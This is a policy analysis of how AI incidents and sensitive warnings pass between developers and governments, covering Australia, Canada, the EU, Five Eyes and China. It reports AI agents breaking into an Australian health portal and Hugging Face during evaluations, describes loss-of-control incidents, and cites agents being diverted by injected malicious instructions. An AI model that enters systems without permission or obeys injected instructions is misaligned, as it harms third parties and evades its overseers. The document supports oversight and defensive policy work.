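No reporting regime clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, comes closest. It calls for signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. If OpenAI knew of its model's involvement on 12 August, the report was due by 17 August, 24 days before the email to Services Australia.

But the report would have gone to the AI Office, which has no stated duty to warn Australia. OpenAI could also have plausibly argued that it didn't have to report the breach, either because the agent reached too little data for it to be "serious" or because the model was an unreleased prototype. The Code covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, but the AI Act's exemption for research and testing might still apply.

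SB 53 would not have helped, because the incident did not meet its definition of a reportable incident. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the published accounts describe an agent that got past the portal's defences, not one that deceived OpenAI. Even if the incident had qualified, the report would have been due by 27 August and would have gone to a recipient in California. The RAISE Act uses the same definition and was not yet in force.

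The federal guidance on control incidents is voluntary and came out only in October. Obernolte's bill might cover the breach as a loss of control, but the victim's government would again depend on someone in the United States to pass on the news.

The Australian government plans to legislate in 2027 and could write a better rule. The duty should cover unreleased models and apply whenever a company has good reason to suspect that its agent entered an Australian system without permission, regardless of how little damage it did. The company should first notify the victim and a national contact point within 72 hours, which matches New York's deadline. Enforcing this against a company in San Francisco would be difficult, but OpenAI sells its products in Australia and has reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

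The law should also require companies to keep the records. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the EU wants companies to track relevant information before an incident happens, because they may otherwise have lost or overwritten it by the time they discover the incident. OpenAI could reconstruct the June breach in August only because it still had the logs.

### Tumbler Ridge

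In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content. It had considered alerting the police but decided that the account did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent threat. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI, which promised to refer more cases to the police and set up a direct contact with them. Tom's Hardware reports that British Columbia has since sued the company and Altman. The case also changed the debate over voluntary standards. Canada signed the Paris Call, which promises early warnings of serious cyber and control incidents. When it did, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau told Global News that anyone who wanted to know how well such standards work could "go talk to the families in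 Tumbler Ridge".

The incident laws would not have produced a warning, because they cover harm that has already happened or a model that misbehaves, and OpenAI's decision in June 2025 concerned a dangerous user. Under the Code, a developer has ten days to report a death that its model directly or indirectly led to, so the report can help an investigation but comes too late to prevent that death.

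A duty to warn the police needs its own threshold, and a low one would also do harm. If a company flags 10,000 accounts for violent language and ten of the users are dangerous, reporting every account would send the police to 999 harmless people, such as novelists, for each dangerous one. Canada's Parliament is better placed to set that threshold than a company's safety team, and it could require the company to record the cases it decided not to refer.

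### Objections to mandatory reporting

Companies can fairly say that a broad definition would produce more reports than officials could handle. If OpenAI reviewed two billion runs and one in a million contained a minor control failure, it would have 2,000 cases to report. To limit the volume, the Code lets companies combine similar incidents and report near misses as aggregate data. Governments could require immediate notice only when an agent reaches someone else's system, and a quarterly summary of other incidents. California already receives quarterly summaries of the risks from large developers' internal use of their models, so the schedule would be familiar.

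Legal exposure is a more serious worry. The Australian taskforce reviewing the Medicare breach is also considering whether OpenAI committed a crime, and lawyers would tell a company in that position to write as little as possible. Signatories to the Code recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but this doesn't stop a prosecutor or a plaintiff from using the facts in it.

A safe harbour, like the one for American pilots, would offer companies more protection. Pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. For AI, a government could promise not to use a company's report as evidence of fault if the company filed it promptly. Investigators could still obtain the logs, and victims could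 still sue. Immunity for the incident itself would go too far, because it would give companies less reason to prevent the next one.

A report can also reveal a weakness that the victim hasn't fixed, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so there is good reason to leave technical details out of the first notice. A foreign government needs to know which organisation is affected, roughly when the incident happened and whom to call. The victim can get the details directly from the developer. According to MeriTalk, Clayton said in October that US officials had told Anthropic to help the organisations affected by its agents patch their systems. An ally could reasonably ask for the same.

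The complaint about duplicate forms is partly right, because a large developer may have to file in the EU, California and New York, each with different definitions and deadlines. Both states can reduce this duplication by designating a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own. A developer that follows the designated rule then complies with the state's rule too, though New York also requires a copy of each report. But neither state can designate a foreign rule, so a report to the EU's AI Office does not satisfy either state's requirement, even though it contains far more information.

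Governments could agree on a single form without agreeing on a single law. The European Commission already has a template for incidents involving general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, and the OECD's criteria supply common terms for the harm. The shared part could fit on one page:

- the developer, the model and a contact who answers the phone;
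- the dates of the incident and of its discovery;
- what happened, and whether it is still going on;
- the victims and the countries they are in;
- what the company has done, and what it wants the authorities to do.

Each government could add its own questions and keep its own deadline. The form should also carry a reference number that stays the same in every country, so that two governments can tell whether their reports describe the same incident. The US government would have little reason to object, since the form would save American companies work and create no new duty for them. The line listing the victims' countries would matter most to allies, because an official in Brussels or New York who reads "Australia" there would at least know which country to warn.

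## Channels for warnings and sensitive information

An official who knows that Australia needs a warning about a weakness must still deliver it without alerting criminals. The private channels available depend on the sender and the intended recipient.

### Between developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that works on AI safety and security, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all six companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information that is too sensitive to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives its scope:

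- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data;
- threats to models, such as a group that is trying to steal the weights;
- dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

Companies may use the information they receive only for safety and security. For example, a company that learns how people disguise questions about pathogens can train its safeguards to recognise such questions. This limit matters because a warning about a dangerous ability also reveals to competitors what the sender's unreleased model can do.

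Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says this has improved their security, but it gives no figures on how many warnings members sent or how quickly, so outsiders can't judge how well the channel would work in an emergency.

No Forum member has its headquarters outside the United States. Google DeepMind is based in London but takes part through its American parent. The Forum's director named the same six firms to a congressional subcommittee in June (Meserole, 2026). The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers, which could include Mistral or Cohere if the Forum considers them close enough to the frontier. Both companies have good reason to ask to be included, because a jailbreak that works on one model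 often works on others. Mistral especially needs such warnings before it releases a model's weights.

The Forum also argues that sharing a warning with other companies should not trigger a legal duty to report it to a government, because companies would then share less. That is reasonable for a minor jailbreak. But if an event meets the legal definition of an incident, the company should still have to report it, even if it has warned other companies.

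### The antitrust dispute

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds outright, including most agreements between competitors to limit output.

A warning about a jailbreak doesn't limit anyone's output. The US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems, and Congress passed a law with an explicit exemption the following year. Congress let the law lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, but it remains a useful model for AI warnings.

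An agreement to slow development carries much more legal risk. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses work and notifies its competitors, who then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement to prosecute. If the companies promise each other to pause, a court could treat the promise as an illegal limit on output. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though still risky. The notices, checks and penalties that make a pause credible would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement exists.

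Safety may not be a good enough defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevents an AI catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise against relying on that.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would need government support. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes Amodei's request as an antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies did not need a waiver to work together on safety, according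 to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Both positions can be right, because much safety work does not involve limiting development.

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, called Amodei's request a red flag. In CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026), he objects to "a few companies in Silicon Valley setting the bar" and then keeping others from following them. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, likewise accused the leading companies of wanting everyone behind them to slow down. Among American critics, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic wanted to slow the race while it was winning.

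Amodei has a good case that companies need legal relief to agree on limits, but a waiver from the administration would not protect them fully. Private plaintiffs could still seek triple damages, and state attorneys general decide for themselves whether to sue. The waiver would not apply abroad either. EU competition law can cover agreements made anywhere if they affect the European market, and Canadian law makes it a crime for competitors to agree to restrict supply. The EU and Canada could therefore demand conditions, such as open membership and published minutes, before they tolerate a deal between American companies.

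Whether Gomez is right depends on what the companies agree to. A limit on only the most capable models would slow Anthropic and OpenAI while Cohere caught up. Cohere has more to fear from expensive safety standards that its competitors write without it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the body that regulates American brokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. FINRA, by contrast, answers to a federal agency that approves most of its rules. If the new authority had no similar check, Gomez's complaint would be fair, even though he also has a commercial interest in making it.

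He might accept a broader arrangement. In December 2025 he said that allies who believe in liberal democracy must lead AI development (Osman, 2025, *Canada signs deals to join forces with EU on AI*). That is close to Amodei's idea of democratic coordination, provided that companies such as Cohere can take part.

Legislation would be legally simpler than a waiver, because companies that obey a law requiring a pause are not conspiring. Amodei published five principles for such legislation on 30 November. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account on a conservative blog, says they include public disclosure of serious incidents and confidential sharing of sensitive material with regulators or independent evaluators. Allied governments could ask Congress to let American regulators pass relevant warnings on to them. Until then, the companies can keep exchanging warnings under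 existing law.

### From a developer to a government

Developers can also brief governments privately about a new ability or an early test result. So far they have made their firmest promises to the US government. In June, for example, Anthropic promised to warn US officials about significant jailbreaks. In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

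A government has to be ready to receive such a warning. The Forum points out that an office that accepts reports may still lack the staff to act on them. Each government should name a contact point staffed day and night, publish its encryption key, and test it with unannounced exercises. Individual agencies can take the simpler step of publishing a "security.txt" file, which many websites already use to tell people where to report a weakness. This costs almost nothing and works better than a general inquiries inbox.

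Amodei wants embedded evaluators to report incidents as well as check safety practices, so they could provide another route if they were allowed to contact foreign governments.

### Between governments

The UK and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work. The two governments want compatible standards that would let each recognise the other's security practices. They will share more information, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports where appropriate. They also plan regular technical exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

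| Arrangement | Promise about information | Route for sensitive warnings |
|---|---|---|
| UK–Canada, October 2026 | Share more on risks, abilities and testing | Five Eyes channels, where appropriate |
| UK–Australia, May 2026 | Share expertise on new abilities, risks and testing | None in the published overview |
| Australia–Canada, March 2026 | Exchange information on risks, tools and evaluations | None; separate arrangements possible |
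| Canada–EU, December 2025 | Deepen contact between the Canadian institute and the AI Office | None |

The UK and Australia also plan joint research and will support the Network's work, according to the *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. MLex's *UK, Australia announce AI security partnership* (2026) adds that the agreement includes staff exchanges. The exchanges could help with warnings, because a British tester who has worked in Canberra will know whom to contact there.

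Canada and the EU have promised less. They agreed to consider detailed cooperation on safety research later and to begin exploratory talks on accepting each other's certificates for AI products, according to the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025). The only early warnings in the statement concern disruptions to semiconductor supplies. In September 2026, Commission President von der Leyen said that Europe wanted to work with Canada and the UK on early warning and model evaluation. The UK and the EU plan a digital partnership for 2027, which could cover AI safety (ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*).

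The memorandum between Australia and Canada, published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, asks the two governments to name contact points within 30 days and write a work plan within 180 days. Neither government has to spend money, and neither can take the other to court over it. Each is expected to keep the other's information confidential and to try to give notice before disclosing it to anyone else. Either can leave with six months' notice.

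A Canadian official who knows whom to contact in Canberra can send an unclassified warning immediately. But the memorandum does not require the official to send it, and a warning that contains classified information has to go through another channel.

### What Five Eyes gives its members

The Five Eyes intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US grew out of a 1946 British–American agreement. Its members already have secure networks, staff with security clearances, and common rules for handling secrets. They also have places to discuss AI, such as the "Ottawa 5", a cyber policy forum that covers new technology and is listed in the Foreign Interference Commission's *Inventory of ongoing Canada-UK bilateral and multilateral engagement on national security issues*.

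In June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint warning to business leaders about AI and cyberattacks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift* describes the partnership as "deep and transparent". The agencies are better prepared than the AI institutes to pass on urgent secret information, but a warning that stays inside an intelligence agency may never reach the testers who could check it.

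Six of the Network's ten members are outside Five Eyes: the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Even within the partnership, the country that supplies a secret normally controls who else may see it. If a British warning contains American intelligence, Canada can't pass that part to the AI Office without US permission, even though the AI Office might have the legal power to make the developer act.

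Countries outside Five Eyes can receive secrets under other agreements. Canada and the EU signed an agreement on protecting classified information in 2017, and the UK has had one with Japan for more than a decade. The parties could use these agreements to share AI warnings if they named the people who should send and receive the warnings. In November 2026, for example, the UK and Norway agreed to explore closer work between their AI bodies, with their national cyber agencies helping to share good practice on cybersecurity (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*).

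### Lessons from computer security

Computer security specialists have handled private warnings for decades. After a worm spread across the early internet in 1988, Carnegie Mellon University set up the first computer emergency response team. Most countries now have a national team that receives reports, checks them and alerts the right people. Many of these teams, including Japanese and European ones, belong to FIRST, an international association, so they can reach each other without going through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

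Banks, hospitals and power companies run information-sharing centres for their sectors. A bank can report an attack to its centre, which warns other banks without naming the victim. The Frontier Model Forum does something similar for AI developers, but it does not include the customers and other organisations that a model might attack.

FIRST maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for messages:

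- **Red:** only the people who receive the message directly may see it.
- **Amber+Strict:** they may share it with colleagues who need to know.
- **Amber:** they may also tell clients who need to know.
- **Green:** they may share it with their wider professional community, but not publicly.
- **Clear:** anyone may see it.

The labels have no legal force and do not replace government secrecy rules. They work because someone who ignores them may stop receiving warnings.

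Security researchers also use coordinated disclosure. They tell a software maker about a weakness privately and give it a deadline to fix the problem before they publish. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days. The deadline gives the maker a reason to act, but the rule for what to publish after it should be different for AI. Users can install a software patch, but a jailbreak may keep working on copies of an open-weight model that nobody can update. The public notice should therefore describe the danger and leave out the working prompts.

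### A warning from discovery to publication

Suppose a tester at the Canadian institute finds a way to disguise requests so that AI models help plan attacks on hospital networks. The method works on a Cohere model, a closed American model and Mistral's Large 4.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A second tester repeats the result, and the institute gives the case a number | Red |
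| 2 March | The three developers' security teams receive the prompts through an encrypted channel | Red |
| 4 March | Named testers in the UK, Japan, the US and the AI Office receive the prompts and try them on other models | Red |
| 9 March | The testers find two more vulnerable models and alert the developers | Red |
| 12 March | Response teams and hospital sharing centres learn what an attack would look like | Amber |
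| 1 April | The closed-model developers report fixes, and the institutes repeat the test | Amber+Strict |
| 15 April | The Canadian institute publishes the type of weakness, the affected models and advice for hospitals | Clear |

The institute allows 45 days in total. That should be enough for the closed models, since Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's safeguards in less than three weeks in June 2026. If someone attacks a hospital on 6 March, the institute should warn hospitals that day, even if the developers need more time.

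Because copies of the old Large 4 will stay in use, the notice should tell hospitals to strengthen their own networks instead of relying on Mistral's fix.

This procedure would impose no new duty on American companies, and the US centre would receive the warning at the same time as other testers. The US government might dislike Canada telling the AI Office about a fault in an American model, but the Canadian institute would not need to release American intelligence because it found the fault through its own work.

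### Barriers and possible remedies

Governments often classify a report because of how they obtained it, even when its advice would be harmless to share. Intelligence agencies already write a second version that leaves out the source. For example, an agency can act on the warning "Check for logins from these addresses since 18 June" without learning who spotted the addresses. Each institute also needs a few staff with security clearances for cases where the omitted details matter.

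Confidentiality complicates evaluations because developers want to protect their model weights and institutes want to keep their test questions private. The US centre began working with the non-profit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential, according to Edwards (2026) in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

One method uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The developer and the institute first check a cryptographic proof of which program the enclave is running. The developer then loads its encrypted weights, and the institute loads its encrypted questions. The program runs the test and releases only the results that both parties have approved. The developer can't train its model on the questions, and the institute never receives the weights.

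In their joint tests, institutes found faults by reading transcripts, and a score alone would hide many of them. The two sides should therefore agree to release some transcripts as well, especially from failed runs. They also have to trust the enclave's hardware, which researchers have sometimes broken.

Similar methods could help after an incident. An Australian agency has a list of internet addresses used to enter its portal, and a developer has a list of addresses that its agents used. Private set intersection can find the addresses that appear on both lists without revealing the rest of either. Scrambling the addresses before exchanging them would not keep them private. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older common type, IPv4, so a computer could scramble every one and compare the results with the scrambled list. Private set intersection prevents this by using secret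 keys.

A warning can also be subject to export controls if it includes controlled software or access to a restricted model. A notice that lists only the victim, the dates and the defensive steps is much less likely to need a licence. For technical follow-up, an institute could rely on a standing authorisation from the Commerce Department.

Hazardous biological or cyber details require tighter limits on sharing. A health minister may need to know that a model gives accurate help with a dangerous procedure, but not the details of that help. A few specialists could inspect the full record in a secure room without taking copies. This is slower than sending a file but prevents accidental forwarding.

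Fear of liability may be the hardest problem. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value when companies expect penalties or lawsuits. A safe harbour like the one for American pilots could cover early warnings as well as formal incident reports.

Companies also know that governments may have to publish their correspondence, as Australia did after the Medicare breach. That release helped the public understand what had gone wrong, so keeping such correspondence secret permanently would be a bad solution. A government could instead tell companies in advance what it expects to publish and when.

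### Who told whom about Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. By 30 July OpenAI's involvement was public, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also named Modal Labs in its account of the incident. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published detailed reports on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI's initial conclusion.

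The private notices are harder to trace. It is unclear when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face directly, or whether it used the Forum's agreement to alert the other five members. There also appears to be no public list of foreign governments that either company informed. Some officials may have received a private call, and any who did not had to rely on the public announcements.

Foreign governments had good reasons to want an early warning. Hugging Face has an office in Paris. Institutes and companies around the world download models from its platform, so they needed to know quickly whether the agents had altered any files.

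The Forum would have been too narrow for this because Hugging Face is not a member. A response team could have labelled the attackers' internet addresses Amber and sent them to AI developers and cloud companies as soon as Hugging Face found them. OpenAI might then have recognised its own agents before 20 July. French and Japanese response teams could have received the same message without access to Five Eyes.

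A second notice on 20 July could have included instructions for other developers to check their own tests. Amodei later acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. The notice could also have included a request for national response teams to look for unexplained visits from AI agents. OpenAI's prototype had already entered Australia's health statistics portal by then, and the portal stayed online for another 57 days.

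## China: what can be shared and what Washington resists

A response team that traces an attack to an AI agent may find that the agent runs on a Chinese model. China is the largest AI developer outside the United States, but it belongs to neither the Network nor the Paris Call, so the team has no one to contact there through the arrangements between allied institutes.

### Who speaks for China

China has no single counterpart to AISI. The closest is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese researchers presented in Paris in February 2025. It links existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces many of the AI rules and requires a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs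 the trade talks with Washington, also leads the talks on AI. A foreign tester may therefore work well with colleagues in Shanghai who have no authority to make commitments.

Chinese developers have made safety promises much like those of Western developers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions voluntary safety commitments that CAICT released in 2024. The first batch of 17 companies included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, signed the Seoul commitments, but METR's March 2025 list of developers with published safety frameworks included no Chinese company.

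The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, released the most detailed Chinese framework in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model must not cross, for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. As written, it is stricter than Cohere's framework, but it doesn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi.

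Since November 2025, China has required most network operators to report a fairly serious cyber incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour. But the duty falls on the operator whose network is affected, so it does not clearly cover a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's network. The reports also go only to Chinese authorities.

An older rule, from 2021, makes sharing harder. Companies must report weaknesses in their software to the industry ministry within two days, and nobody may pass an unpublished weakness to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. A tester in Shanghai who found a weakness in a Canadian company's software could tell the company but not Canada's AI safety institute. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a weakness, but a foreign tester who sends one to a Chinese developer should assume that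 the ministry will see it.

China's main international proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang put forward in July 2025 with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. It would work on both safety and poorer countries' access to AI. That appeals to many governments outside the Network, but Washington wants its allies to help resist this kind of Chinese influence.

### Models that nobody can recall

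Several of China's best models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, are open-weight, so any institute can test them and any criminal can run them.

Governments have mostly restricted the apps. Australia, for example, banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025, partly over worries about where data would go. That is a reasonable rule for an app, but someone who runs the model's weights on a computer in Melbourne sends no data to China.

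If Kimi K3 turned out to be dangerous, the Chinese government could order Moonshot to delete its copies, but copies already downloaded in Toronto would keep running. Moonshot has no logs from those copies, so if someone used one to attack a Canadian hospital, Canadian investigators would probably know more about the attack than Moonshot. Chinese cooperation matters much more for accidents inside Chinese laboratories before a model is released, when foreigners can't yet download the weights.

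### What the testers found

In September 2025 the US centre published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

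The last result matters most to a business, because an agent that reads email will eventually read one from an attacker. The jailbreak result matters less than it seems, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The centre also compared prices and counted how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives, which has more to do with its job of promoting American AI than with testing safety. A sceptical government can download the same models and check the numbers, but the numbers are old because DeepSeek has since replaced all three models.

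In a more recent estimate, from July 2026, the UK institute put two leading Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. If the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles every four months, a model four months behind can complete tasks half as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind can complete tasks about 30% as long (2^(−7/4) ≈ 0.30).

When an American model shows a new hacking ability, the lag gives defenders such as hospitals perhaps four to seven months to fix their systems before anyone can download a model that can do the same. This assumes that Chinese developers keep publishing their weights. Ordinary criminals may gain more than the lag suggests, because they can't get Mythos 5. A Chinese model that trails it could still be the strongest one they can run without safeguards.

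US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He may be right about the attacks, but OpenAI's agents carried out the best-documented break-ins of 2026, in Australia and at Hugging Face. Chinese laboratories may have had similar accidents without disclosing them, which is a reason to ask them.

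### A test for what rivals can share

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of the devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, both sides gained from preventing an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapon secrets.

They ask four questions about joint work on AI safety in each of four areas: could it make AI in general more capable, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival an opening to do harm?

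| Area | More capable AI? | Help for the rival? | Other secrets exposed? | An opening for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about a model, a chip or a data centre | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if both sides already know what is being checked | Possibly, about chips and site security | Yes, through a hidden backdoor |
| Protocols: shared definitions and good practice | No | Very little | Avoidable by choosing the topic | Not directly, though a state can steer standards to its own advantage |
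| Infrastructure: shared software and computing power | Possibly, since most tools have several uses | Some, but visible to the partner | Sometimes | Yes, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations | Only indirectly | Yes, through elicitation techniques | Yes, for cyber and weapons tests | Little from shared questions, more from joint tests |

They conclude that verification and protocols are the most suitable areas for cooperation between rivals. Their test covers only the risks of cooperation, so it can't show which projects are worth pursuing. Their analysis also dates from early 2025 and needs updating. For example, they discuss a shared international computing cluster, but Washington has since restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, so a cluster open to Chinese partners might now break American rules.

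Verification has a similar difficulty. If two countries agreed not to train a model above a certain size, inspectors could try to confirm this from records of chip use, but designing a tamper-proof record takes detailed knowledge of the chip. Many of those chips are Nvidia's, and the US government is unlikely to let a Canadian laboratory study their weak points with Chinese colleagues. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find flaws, which would make a hidden backdoor easier to catch. A method that works on any type of chip would also reveal less about the chips.

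Test methods are safer to discuss with Chinese testers now than Bucknall and colleagues suggest. They worry that elicitation techniques could help a rival improve its own models. Unpublished techniques could, but discussing the Network's advice on prompts and settings gives away very little, because it has been online since July 2026 and Chinese testers can read it there.

Dangerous results, by contrast, can be shared only in part. If the Canadian institute found that Kimi K3 gives accurate help with a pathogen when someone words the request in a certain way, Moonshot would need to know what kind of request gets through and which safeguard failed, but not how the expert marked the answers. Those marks are the most dangerous part of the file, because anyone can download the model and produce a hundred suggestions, but only the marks show which ones would work.

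A result about an unreleased American model should not go to Beijing without the consent of the developer and the US government. A competitor could learn from even a single score that an approach works. Weights, training methods and anything learned from examining the internals of a closed model should require the same consent. The internals of open-weight models are already public, so researchers in both countries can publish what they find there.

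Incident categories are probably the easiest thing to share. A common definition of "an agent that entered someone else's system without permission" reveals no secrets, and the Chinese side seems interested. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, the Chinese expert Gong Ke proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who advises the government on AI, wanted restrictions to target systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own goals. That description is close to the American definition of a control incident.

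Both men rejected Amodei's and Altman's calls for more caution about the pace of development, and Gao said that development matters more than anything else. An ally that opens talks with China by proposing a pause is likely to get nowhere, but it might reach agreement on a definition.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Trump, AI became part of the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a first dialogue on AI took place during the September round of those talks. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* adds that He Lifeng and Scott Bessent chaired it.

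Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 September the two sides announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and the Chinese text "in November". The White House also wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". It said the leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but neither the Chinese government's statement nor Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) used it.

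Neither text defines an incident or names the people at each end of the line. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would count. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant, thinks unauthorised access by an agent would be a likely trigger, which would also cover cases like Australia's.

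Triolo also points out that each government first needs its own mandatory reporting system for companies, which the United States still lacks at the federal level. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese ministry instead of the Australian portal, no one would have used the hotline for about 54 days, until the company noticed, and Chinese investigators might have concluded that an American intelligence agency was responsible.

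Chinese officials seem to want firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to state television, spoke to people close to the Chinese negotiators. Its article, carried by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists what the US-China channel should settle: which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. The last item is ambitious, since the two governments haven't yet agreed on a name for the technology.

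Bessent's aims were more modest. In a November speech in New York, he said he hoped to set up a warning channel and to exchange standards for testing models, according to Phoenix Television's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, which may satisfy the American wording. UDN reported that the two sides had also confirmed a separate dialogue for 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue happened. According to UDN, the agreed deadline is the end of the fourth quarter, so a December meeting might still satisfy it.

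Bessent said the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but for now this is only the American description of their conversation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions preventing safety risks and keeping AI under human control, but it names no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

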